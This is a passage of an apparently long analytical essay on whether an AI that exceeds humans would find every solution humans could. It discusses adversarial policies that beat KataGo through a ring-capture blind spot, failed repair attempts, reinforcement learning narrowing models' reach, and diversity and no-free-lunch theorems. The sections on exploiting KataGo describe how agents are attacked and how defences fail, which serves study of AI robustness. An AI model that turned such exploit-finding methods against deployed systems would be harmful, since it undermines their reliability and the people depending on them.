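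An adversary trained by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could feed positions into KataGo's neural network to predict the replies, but it had no access to the network's internal values. It began by playing randomly against early, weak versions of KataGo. When it won often enough, the researchers moved it to stronger versions and then allowed KataGo more search.

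A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first adversary got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the strict scoring rules for computer Go. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then blocked such passes, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The researchers trained a new adversary against the protected version, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training had taken. The adversary also beat unprotected KataGo, winning every game when KataGo did not search. KataGo plays better when it takes more search steps per move, each of which adds a position to the continuations it examines. More search made the weakness harder to exploit but did not remove it. With 4,096 steps per move, which the researchers estimate makes it much stronger than any human, KataGo lost 97% of games. With ten million, which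 would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it still lost 72%.

The new adversary leads KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones, then slowly surrounds and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the capture. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes a game in which KataGo could have saved its ring and won easily until the adversary's move 189. Even someone who had played for only a few months might have found a saving move. KataGo was not efficient at Go, because people could see that its moves were wrong.

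The adversary is such a poor Go player that amateurs beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Since professionals beat amateurs, no ranking from strongest to weakest can fit all these results.

People soon learned to win in the same way. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games, then played without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on an online Go server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a professional almost certain to beat anyone. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI* cites a Financial Times report that he won 14 of 15 games against KataGo. The method worked on other programs too. According to *Human games*, a page of the project's website, he won six of nine games against Leela Zero when it used 4,096 search steps per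 move, and also beat it when it used 100,000.

Whether humans "could find" this strategy depends on what tools they may use. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before their adversarial program did. The attack counts as a solution humans could find only if they may train a program to look for it. But people didn't need a program to see the defensive moves that KataGo missed.

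The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* bases the conclusion in its title on the human wins. The disagreement is partly about what "superhuman" means. KataGo is superhuman by a large margin if we compare its results in normal games with those of professionals. But it does not match humans on every position, and its results in normal games did not guarantee that it would.

KataGo can misjudge positions with large rings of stones, but these hardly ever occur in normal games, which is a good reason to trust its analysis of an ordinary game. Their rarity is less reassuring in a contest, where the opponent helps choose the positions and can exploit the same weakness in every game.

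### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with a ring attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the updated network, even when KataGo searched only 32 steps per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the updated networks. It used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against KataGo searching 4,096 steps per move.

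In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three kinds of repair meant to make a program "human robust", so that no opponent could lead it into a game-losing blunder that a human would not make. This requirement is narrower than efficiency, since a program could meet it and still make many small mistakes that experts notice.

More practice against ring attacks did not make KataGo human robust. A new adversary used a different attack, getting KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rules prevented it from recapturing. This adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network when the network used 512 search steps. A modified ring attack won 65% of games against the same network with 4,096 steps. With 65,536 steps, *Adversarial policies in Go* reports a 27% win rate for the modified ring attack. After the developers added examples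 of both attacks to KataGo's training, Tseng and colleagues trained another ring adversary, which won 56% of games against the May 2024 network even with 65,536 steps.

In a separate experiment, the researchers alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries. The final adversary took about a quarter as much computing power to train as the defended network, and it won 42% of games with KataGo again searching 65,536 steps.

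Tseng and colleagues also suspected that the network's design was a cause. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbouring areas and so might fail to recognise a large ring. They trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached the level of top human players, but a ring adversary still beat it in 78% of games. They now consider self-play a more likely cause. A program that only plays opponents that judge groups the same way may never learn that its judgement of rings is wrong.

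The repairs did make attacks harder. For example, one new adversary won 81% of games against the network from the nine-round experiment when that network searched 512 steps per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Any one known attack was also easy to defend against. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a full defence. Their results are strong evidence that the weakness is hard to remove, but not that it is permanent.

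### Where engines stand now

Even the world's best Go player does not expect to beat a top engine on equal terms. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world number one, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin chose the handicap because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game". He lost the first game after KataGo played an unusual second move that he thought might have been a one-point mistake. A move that looks slightly wrong can still be a good choice against a particular opponent, and this one made a month of Shin's preparation useless.

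Shin won the other two games. The result was a surprise because some analysts had suggested that top players might need six stones against the best engines, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). The time limits helped him. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that Shin had five hours per game, plus 30 seconds per move after that. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Three games under these conditions are too few to measure the gap precisely, and Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

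The match also doesn't show whether the newest networks still misjudge rings, because Shin concentrated on territory and avoided aggressive fighting in the deciding game. The latest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and later training may have made KataGo stronger. Still, the handicaps show how much the way a player wins can matter. The best player in the world took two extra stones to beat KataGo at normal Go, whereas Pelrine, an amateur, had given a KataGo program nine extra stones and won with the ring attack.

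## The arguments that exceeding humans is enough

KataGo plays ordinary Go far better than professionals but still overlooks defensive moves that a near-beginner could find. Someone who thinks that exceeding humans is enough can reply that KataGo is a narrow program, and that an AI with general abilities far beyond people's would have no such gaps. Four arguments support this reply, based on the definition of superintelligence, an AI's ability to run human methods alongside its own, its ability to correct its own errors, and the record of machines that have already overtaken people.

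### The argument from definition

1. A superintelligence does at least as well as any human at every task.
2. Finding a solution to a given problem is a task.
3. An AI that exceeds human capability is a superintelligence.
4. Therefore an AI that exceeds human capability solves every problem at least as well as any human.

The argument is valid, and the first premise is true by stipulation, like Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine. We can accept the second premise if each problem counts as a separate task. Only the third premise is about AI systems that somebody might build, and it needs evidence.

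Tests can provide only part of that evidence. Suppose testers draw 1,000 problems at random and no human beats the AI on any of them. Exceptions must then be rare, but they may still exist. If people did better on 0.3% of all problems, a sample of 1,000 would still have about a 5% chance of containing no exception:

0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05

In a field with a million problems, that would leave 3,000 on which people find something better.

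The argument is persuasive partly because "exceeds human capability" can change its meaning halfway through. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes this kind of mistake in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), a reply to the software developer Maciej Cegłowski. "A implies B" and "B implies C" both seem obvious, so people conclude that A implies C, but B meant something different each time. In this argument, an AI that wins on every test so far is taken to exceed humans, and an AI that exceeds humans is taken to match every human solution. The first step holds if exceeding humans means getting a higher overall score, but the second holds only if it means doing at least as well on every problem. MIRI agrees that a lot of "low-grade futurism" makes such mistakes but knows of no case in which Bostrom does. It adds that an argument can use vague terms without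 using any of them in two senses.

Many definitions are too weak to support the third premise. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) uses "superhuman" for systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human. But even the most capable human can't do everything that other people can. AI Impacts (2022) notes that no single brain performs as well as every other brain on all tasks. The existence of human brains therefore doesn't prove that one machine could match everybody with only the resources of a single brain. For example, if each brain had room for only one career's worth of knowledge, a machine that could do any career would need much more storage than a brain has.

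Even Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, as given in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, requires superiority to humans only in "virtually all" domains. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* argues that a general AI would probably specialise, which is a reason to expect exceptions. An AI that improved itself would tend to learn electrical engineering before impressionist painting, because resources and infrastructure help with almost any goal. It might learn to paint later if it had a reason to, but until then some human painters could be better.

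The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, builds even more into the definition. He calls an agent general if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. This makes AGI and superintelligence the same thing, and he concludes that the debate about how fast one would lead to the other "resolves to hard takeoff, from definitions", meaning a very rapid jump. But the definition doesn't establish whether a particular machine is general in this sense, or how long it would take to learn what it can learn. Yampolskiy's comparison with animals also counts against the third premise. He writes that humans are not a "superset" of animal intelligences, because animals can do some things that people can't. People are far ahead of dolphins on almost any overall measure, for example, but can't learn to communicate as dolphins do.

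### The argument from inclusion

1. An AI can run any method that humans use to solve problems.
2. It can run those methods in addition to its own.
3. The best solution in a larger set is at least as good as the best solution in any part of that set.
4. Therefore the AI's best solution is at least as good as the best human one.

Yampolskiy supplies the first premise. He writes that people can't carry out some computer algorithms, but "computers can run any algorithm a human is using". Skills are also hard to transfer between people, whereas an AI could in theory combine everyone's.

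The third premise is simple mathematics. If H is the set of solutions that human methods produce and A is the set that the AI's own methods produce, then

best of (H and A together) ≥ best of H

Suppose Ana's dinner planner considers every idea her friends would have had, along with its own. Its candidates then include the barbecue by the river, even if its own ideas are poor.

Unlike the argument from definition, this argument explains how an AI could come to match people in every case. But the explanation has little to do with exceeding humans. A mediocre AI could satisfy the premises if it ran every human method, while a brilliant one that worked in an entirely different way might not. AlphaZero, for example, surpassed human players without learning from human games, so it did not include human methods for recognising a fortress. Yampolskiy himself thinks that an AI that combined the abilities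 of the machines of 2020 would on average outperform any one person, "but perhaps not humanity as a whole".

The first premise is also hard to satisfy. An AI can run a human method only if somebody can turn the method into a program or the AI can learn it. An experienced mathematician may be unable to explain why she tried one construction before another. Language models learn a good deal from what people write, but people tend to write down the proof that worked and leave out the failed attempts. The solutions humans could find also include those they would reach by methods nobody has invented yet.

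### What it costs to run every method

In theory, an AI doesn't need to know the human methods, because it can run every possible program. The mathematician Leonid Levin described a way to do this in 1973. His procedure, universal search, works on problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as finding the factors of a large number. It divides its time among all programs and gives shorter ones more, with a program L bits long getting a share of 1/2^L. It checks each candidate solution the programs produce and stops when one is correct.

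If some program of L bits can find a solution and check it in time t, universal search will succeed, apart from some overhead, within about

2^L × t

For a 20-bit program that runs in one second, this comes to about a million seconds, or 12 days. A 100-bit program is only as long as a dozen characters of text, but if it runs in one second, universal search may need about 1.3 × 10^30 seconds, roughly three trillion times the age of the universe. Theorists still find the result interesting because the factor 2^L does not grow with the size of the problem. But a program that captured a human expert's method would surely be far longer than 100 bits.

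In 2002, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter published an algorithm that searches through all possible proofs for programs that provably solve a given problem within a provable time limit. Meanwhile, it runs the program with the best time limit found so far. On large enough problems, the total time is at most about five times the limit for the best such program, plus some smaller terms. This replaces Levin's enormous multiplier with a factor of five, but one of the added terms is the time needed to find the proof. If the proof is 1,000 bits long, finding it takes at least on the order of 2^1000 steps, a number with 302 digits. The result also covers only methods that have such a proof, which excludes a chemist's hunch about which compound to try next.

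A practical AI would run a short list of promising methods. If it splits its time equally among k methods, each takes k times as long. Suppose an AI has ten hours for a problem. Its own method needs eight hours, and a human method it could copy needs six. Either would succeed alone, but if the AI splits its time equally, each gets five hours and neither finishes. The third premise is still true, but the AI no longer produces all the solutions in the larger set.

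Speed can make up for this. If an AI runs human methods s times as fast as people do, each of k methods takes

k/s × the time a person needs

An AI that is 1,000 times as fast as a person could split its time among 200 methods and finish each in a fifth of the time a person would need. With 5,000 methods, each would take five times as long as it takes a person. The AI could also run the methods in parallel on more computers, which would cost more money but take no extra time. In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect that running today's human capabilities at much larger scale and speed could by itself produce results "qualitatively beyond what humans accomplish". So the inclusion argument is strong where the useful human methods are few, known and need little computing. Even there, the AI must pick the best of the resulting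 answers, and it may discard the human one.

Yampolskiy also considers an objection from the "no free lunch" theorems. Any two search algorithms perform the same when averaged equally over every possible problem, so one that does better on some problems must do worse on others. He replies that an AI can choose among many algorithms, so the theorems don't apply to it. That reply fails because a program that chooses among search algorithms is itself a search algorithm. Yampolskiy also quotes a better reply from the AI researcher François Chollet. The theorems give every possible problem equal weight, but the problems that arise in our universe are a very different mix. An AI could therefore match humans on all the problems anyone cares about and do worse only on problems that never come up.

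### The argument from self-correction

A commenter on Arbital's entry on efficiency offers the following short proof that a superintelligence would be efficient at every task:

1. An AI will not knowingly be biased, because it would correct any bias it knew about.
2. A superintelligence is by definition better than humans at predicting the errors that remain in its own predictions.
3. Suppose that humans can predict one of those errors.
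4. Then by premise 2 the superintelligence can predict it too.
5. It would therefore know that it was biased, which contradicts premise 1.
6. So humans cannot predict any of its remaining errors.

The comment's last line has "efficient" where the proof needs "inefficient", but the intended reasoning is clear.

Premise 1 is plausible for estimates. If you know your thermometer reads two degrees too high, you subtract two. The gap is in step 4, because an AI can be better than humans at predicting its errors overall without predicting every error that humans can.

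Suppose an AI's estimates contain 100 systematic errors. When the AI reviews the estimates, it finds and corrects 95 of the errors, whereas human reviewers would have found only 40. The AI is clearly better at this task, but given only these totals, the humans could have found all five of the errors it missed, or none of them.

Step 4 does follow if premise 2 is read more strictly, to mean that the superintelligence can predict every error that any human can predict. But the premise then nearly assumes the conclusion, so anyone who doubted the conclusion would doubt the premise too. The looser reading is plausible, but the proof fails under it.

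More rounds of review would help if each had a fresh chance of finding what the last one missed. If every round found half of the remaining errors, 100 errors would shrink to about three after five rounds. But an AI may miss the same error in every review for the same reason. KataGo's search kept re-examining its threatened ring and still missed the danger.

Arbital's entry acknowledges that efficiency depends on more than a willingness to correct errors. The AI must always be able to learn a model of the world that predicts at least as well as any human or human institution's model. If people could consider a true hypothesis that the AI could not, they would sometimes make better predictions. To be efficient in its strategies, the AI must also be able to search at least as wide a range of them as people can. The self-correction argument therefore works only if something like the inclusion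 argument is true.

The proof is also about predictions, and a plan can be poor without containing a mistaken prediction. Ana's planner may judge every sit-down meal perfectly but never consider a barbecue, in which case it has made no estimate of the barbecue that anyone could correct.

Someone who sees that a share is underpriced can buy it, which pushes the price up, so market prices gradually come to reflect what many people know. Investors who spot a company's mistake have no similar way to profit by fixing it, and Arbital gives this as the reason such mistakes persist. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* says that corporations are not epistemically efficient relative to humans, except perhaps in limited areas for the few that run well-funded internal prediction markets with many participants. A large company can design an aircraft that no employee could design alone, and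 still make mistakes that its employees foresee. Being more capable than each employee does not give the company a way to use what they all know.

An AI could have such a channel if people told it about the errors they saw. It could then correct those errors and benefit from human knowledge much as a market does. But people would still be contributing to the solution, so this can't justify leaving the whole search to the AI.

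### The argument from precedent

1. Where machines have overtaken people, they soon moved so far ahead that people had nothing to add.
2. The same will happen in every other domain where machines overtake people.
3. Therefore, soon after an AI exceeds humans in a domain, it will match any solution they could find there.

Yampolskiy makes a similar claim when he writes that an AI able to learn a domain "will quickly go from Hypohuman to Hyperhuman performance", from below human level to far above it. He also quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared computer progress to water flooding a landscape. The water had long covered arithmetic and memorisation in the lowlands and was reaching chess and theorem proving in the foothills. Moravec expected it to eventually submerge the peaks, such as hand-eye coordination and social interaction. The image makes it easy to think that once an AI surpasses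 humans in a domain, it can do everything humans can do there.

Chess and Go support a weaker version of the first premise. Machines moved far ahead of people in both games, but human advice still improved chess programs for years afterwards, and people could still point to KataGo's blunders. Observers also disagree about how sudden the gains were. In a published chat about AI forecasting with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano suspects that Yudkowsky overestimates how big a jump AlphaGo was. Even a sudden jump in overall strength would be little evidence about whether people could still solve particular positions that the program misjudged.

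These games are also unusually favourable to machines. The rules are fixed, a computer can determine who has won, and a program needs only computing power to play millions of practice games. A medical researcher has to wait years to learn whether a treatment prolongs life, and an AI doing the same research may have to as well. If exceptions survive in games, where practice is so easy to get, an AI that has just overtaken people elsewhere is unlikely to have eliminated every exception.

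The number of precedents is small too. Suppose we count arithmetic, checkers, chess and Go, and generously treat all four as complete successes. If the pattern held in only 47% of domains, four randomly chosen domains would all fit it about 5% of the time:

0.47^4 ≈ 0.05

Four successes are thus weak evidence for a claim about every domain, especially since people mention these four because machines did so well in them.

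One of Arbital's commenters gives an example from outside games, the driving directions in Google Maps. The program usually has far more information about roads and traffic than any driver. Even so, the commenter guesses that when a route seems stupid, there is about a 40% chance that it really is.

The precedents do support two other conclusions, that human ability is not a natural limit for machines and that machines' lead over humans can become very large. Shah and colleagues assume the same about AI in general, since they see no fundamental obstacle to AI surpassing human level. Their example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, and they consider its intuitive grasp of proteins far beyond any human's. With a lead that large, the machine is likely to do better in any one case, but humans might still do better in a few.

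### Does it matter whether an AI is smarter in every way?

Arbital's commenters also disagreed about whether efficiency deserves so much attention. The entry uses the concept to argue that corporations are not superintelligences, since people can often see how a company could better achieve its own goals. The commenter who doubted that being "smarter in every way" is an important threshold for safety or economic value objected to this use of the concept. This was probably Paul Christiano, but GreaterWrong's copy of the page doesn't show commenters' names.

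According to the comment, most discussions concern systems that are smarter than humans only in some ways, and efficiency is sufficient for many interesting effects but necessary for almost none of them. Yampolskiy similarly thinks that superiority in "a few strategic domains" is enough to make an AI dangerous.

More surprisingly, the commenter claims that assuming an AI is smarter in every way makes the safety problem easier. As a first step, he is willing to assume an AI that is efficient relative to an average college graduate. Presumably such an AI would at least not misjudge what people want in ways that a graduate could foresee. According to another comment on the page, an efficient AI would also lack the typical weakness of robots in films, which fail to understand love or self-sacrifice.

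The reply to the sceptic, also unsigned in that copy, gives four reasons for keeping the concept:

- Efficiency is extremely plausible given enough raw cognitive power.
- It provides a short answer when someone predicts that a very capable AI will follow a plan that a human could improve on.
- Market prices and superhuman game programs are familiar precedents.
- It helps to distinguish superintelligences from much weaker things such as corporations.

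The reply concedes that people often assume efficiency when their conclusion needs much less, but adds that an AI that is not efficient in any domain is irrelevant because it could not even play superhuman chess. This repeats the mistake in the argument from definition by assuming that being superhuman at chess implies being efficient at chess, which Arbital's own entry denies.

The sceptic is right that an AI could be dangerous or valuable without being efficient, and the reply doesn't deny it. But efficiency does matter, as the reply says, to a forecaster who reasons that an AI will have any plan a human can think of. For that purpose, the AI needs to be efficient only in the domain of the plan, which raw cognitive power makes more likely but doesn't guarantee. The comment allows one exception, which is how hard it becomes for humans to do anything useful. People who plan to hand research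 over to AI or try to date the end of useful human work are asking about this exception, so whether an AI is smarter in every way matters a great deal to them.

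## Whether a better solver also reaches every solution humans reach

An AI that ran every human method would reach every solution people could find. But real AI systems search in their own ways, and one that succeeds more often than people do may still never produce some of the solutions people find.

Researchers test reach by giving a system many attempts at each problem. They measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

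pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose system A always solves half the problems in a set and never solves the others, while system B solves every problem 2% of the time. With one attempt per problem, A wins by 50% to 2%. With 200 attempts, A still solves 50%, but B solves about 98%:

1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 0.98

B overtakes A at the 35th attempt. A is the better choice for someone who can make only one attempt, but it will never solve half of the problems.

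Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct, even if nobody could tell which one. It therefore measures whether a model can produce a solution separately from whether anyone can recognize it. The result also depends on the number of attempts. A language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write out almost any solution. In practice, a model can reach a solution only if it produces it within a feasible number of attempts.

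### Training that raises the average and narrows the reach

Real language models can behave somewhat like A and B. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way of making models better at mathematics and programming. In this training, the model attempts many problems, a computer checks the answers, and the kinds of attempt that succeeded become more likely.

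For mathematics, they used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion. They allowed up to 128 attempts per problem on most test sets and up to 1,024 on the hardest. The trained models did better on one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. The researchers saw the same pattern in programming and in problems that included images. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics and tested it on 821 new problems:

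| Stage of training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model was almost three times as likely to succeed on a single attempt, but it solved fewer problems in 256 attempts. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, another trained model failed to solve four that its starting model could solve, and solved one that its starting model could not.

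These comparisons show that a solver can become much better on average while losing solutions that a weaker solver still finds. Both solvers are AI systems, so the results don't show that people solve anything the trained models miss.

### Does the training really lose solutions?

One objection is that some of the base models' correct answers were luck, since a model given hundreds of attempts at a mathematics problem may reach the right number by faulty reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used another language model to check the reasoning, and counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every number of attempts (k) up to 1,024.

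Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read some of the successful attempts. The base model produced at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest grade-school problems it solved, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. Luck is also a poor explanation for the programming results, because a program is very unlikely to pass a whole set of tests by accident. Lucky answers probably exaggerated the base models' advantage in mathematics, but they don't account for all of it.

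Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that reach usually shrinks but deny that the model learns nothing new. During training, a model typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If one of the eight succeeds, its estimated success rate is 1/8, and its chance of solving the problem in 256 attempts is already almost exactly 100%:

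1 − (7/8)^256 ≈ 1

More practice on that problem cannot increase the range of problems the model can solve, but it can make the model use its most common approaches more often and others less. In their experiment, increasing training from five passes through the problems to 20 raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. When the researchers trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult test sets.

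A total can hide such gains and losses, so Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared models question by question. They gave each model at least 1,024 attempts at most questions, and up to 16,384 at some. One small model had received unusually long reinforcement learning meant to encourage exploration. Over 3,404 questions, it gained 48 that its starting model had never solved and lost 175 that its starting model had solved. Losses also outnumbered gains for every other model they tested, though some differences were small. For example, one 14-billion-parameter model gained eight questions, lost 23 and kept 2,418.

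On one of their puzzles, a hard problem about colouring networks, an earlier version of the small model succeeded 96% of the time on one attempt, against 12% for its starting model. Both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts, so the training had made correct answers quicker to find without adding new ones. On a puzzle about counting legs, the trained model scored 28% on one attempt, against 4% for the starting model, but after 1,024 attempts it scored 30% against 40%. On a few other puzzles the trained model kept its lead at the largest number of attempts tested, which suggests that reinforcement learning can sometimes expand the range of problems a model can solve.

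More recent evidence is also mixed. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 grade-school problems that a small model answered correctly only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, but the problems were easy, so this is weak evidence about problems near the limit of what a model can do. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes a much larger model, with a trillion parameters. Its pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while its pass@1 kept climbing.

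Researchers disagree about what a model must already know before reinforcement learning can add something new. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), models learned to combine two skills in new ways as long as they had mastered each one separately. In *Select and Improve* (2026), even models that knew the separate skills learned to solve long chains of problems only if they had already seen examples of two-part chains.

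The narrowing is also partly reversible. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) studies a number puzzle and traces the narrowing to the first step of a solution. The trained model had almost stopped choosing some first steps, but it could still finish the solution if the researchers started it on one of them. Changes aimed at the first step restored up to 38% of solution coverage without lowering pass@1. Wu and colleagues also trained a model to imitate worked solutions from the same set of problems used for reinforcement learning, and its reach stayed the same or grew on all six test sets. Training can therefore improve a model's average without reducing its reach, but developers who measure only the average may not notice when its reach shrinks.

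### Many models with similar answers

If one AI misses a solution, another might find it. As with the crowd of 1,000 people, this works only if the AIs don't all fail on the same problems.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared language models' answers to 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They collected 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models and scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Most of the metaphors compared time to a river, and two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

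These figures are less striking than they look, because answers to the same request share a subject and a format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity of pairs of answers that responded to the same request with clearly different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so the shared subject and format don't fully explain the similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, but the rest included dozens of less common comparisons, such as a pickpocket and a glacier. Changing only the instructions also made the answers more varied.

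Neither study collected human answers, so we don't know whether people's answers would have been more varied. A narrow range of metaphors is also only indirect evidence about hard problems. Models may all choose the river because it is an obvious metaphor and the request didn't require a better one. Still, anyone relying on several AI systems to catch what the others miss should check whether they all miss the same things.

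### The average person and the most creative people

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on a test in which each participant lists ten words that are as different from one another as possible. A computer scores the list by how far apart the words are in meaning. The researchers had lists from 100,000 people and asked each model for 500 lists.

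GPT-4 scored higher than the average person. When the researchers set it to choose words more randomly, its average score was higher than 72% of the human scores. But none of the models they tested, released between January 2023 and June 2025, matched the average score of the top half of people. The gap was larger for the top quarter and largest for the top tenth. People also chose a far wider range of words. GPT-4 Turbo put "ocean" in more than 90% of its lists, while the most common human choice, "car", appeared in 1.4%.

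The comparison favors humans more than it appears to. The researchers selected the top tenth of people by their scores on this same test, so that group included some people who were lucky with their words, but they averaged all 500 of each model's lists. To test which solutions each side can reach, we would compare the best lists from both, with the same number of attempts. The comparison of word range also sets one model answering 500 times against thousands of different people, and one person who wrote 500 lists would repeat words too. It is still relevant here, because the claim is about any solution that humans could find, and humans differ from one another.

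Unusual words score well on the test whether or not they would help solve anything, so it doesn't show that creative people find useful solutions that models miss. It does show that the average person can be a misleading standard, because a model can beat the average and still score well below thousands of the people in the sample. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* covers 35 models, ranging from 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters, on the same test. Making models larger improved their scores less and less.

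### When copies of the best solver lose to a mixed group

The economists Lu Hong and Scott Page published a well-known theorem about diverse groups in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004). *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* explains that group members in their model take turns. One member improves a solution until they get stuck, another continues from there, and the group stops when nobody can improve the solution further.

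An invented example shows how a weaker solver can help. There are four possible solutions, worth 0, 50, 80 and 100. Solvers A and B each start from one of them and improve it as far as they can.

| Value of starting solution | Value A reaches | Value B reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 80 | 80 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

A averages 90 over the four starting points, and B averages 62.5. Two copies of A still average 90, because they get stuck in the same place. But A and B together reach 100 from every starting point, because B can improve the solution worth 80 where A gets stuck.

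Hong and Page's theorem compares a group of the best individuals with a randomly chosen group, both drawn from a very large pool that contains many copies of each type of solver. In the example, the ten best individuals would all be copies of A. If A and B are equally common in the pool, ten random members would have about a 99.8% chance of including both types, and any group with both types always reaches 100. The groups have to be large enough, because a random pair includes both types only half the time and averages about 88, slightly less than two copies of A.

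The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- All solvers agree on how good each solution is, and none of them ever makes a solution worse.
- No solver can reach the best solution from every starting point.
- Whenever a solution falls short of the best, at least one type of solver can improve it.
- One type of solver has a higher average than all the others.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. A random group large enough to include every type of solver cannot get stuck, because the theorem assumes that somebody can always improve the solution, whereas a group of identical solvers gets stuck wherever one of them does. She also gave a counterexample to the published theorem, which needs the additional assumption that no two solutions are equally good. In her view, the mathematics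 did not support claims about diversity in real institutions.

Thompson's criticism is convincing when applied to people. A university that hired the ten best mathematicians would not get ten people who think identically. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* also cites earlier research in which individual ability tended to matter more than diversity on difficult technical problems. According to *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?*, diversity helps most when there are many places to get stuck and many different ways to search.

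The assumption about copies is less strange for AI, since a company can run thousands of copies of its best model. Adding another thousand may achieve less than adding one weaker solver that searches differently. But the theorem doesn't establish whether humans would be that solver. It assumes that for any solution short of the best, some type of solver can improve it, and whether people can improve on an AI's best solution is the question we are trying to answer. A different way of searching also doesn't have to come from people, as the team of varied AlphaZero players showed.

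### What no free lunch means

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to give a more general reason to expect any AI to miss something. David Wolpert and William Macready proved the versions for search in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997).

Three closed boxes each contain either a prize or nothing, so there are eight possible arrangements. A solver may open two boxes, and whichever two it opens, it finds at least one prize in six of the eight arrangements. Seeing inside the first box before choosing the second doesn't change this result, because the contents of one box reveal nothing about the others when all eight arrangements count equally.

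The theorems extend this to any finite number of possible solutions with any finite set of values, so a search method that does better on some problems must do worse on others.

However, those other problems may never arise. Most of the possible problems the theorems average over have no pattern, so a good solution gives no clue about where to find a better one. Real problems usually have patterns. For example, a sauce with slightly less salt will taste much like the original, so a cook can improve it a little at a time. Because our universe presents a very different mix of problems, as Chollet replied, the theorems have little practical relevance.

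The theorems also compare methods that examine equal numbers of solutions. A solver that opens all three boxes finds a prize in seven of the eight arrangements and never does worse than one that opens two. An AI that can examine a million candidates while people examine a hundred might likewise match them on every problem, and the theorems don't rule this out. Even with equal budgets, the theorems don't show whether people care about any of the problems on which they would win.

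### Finding a different solution that is just as good

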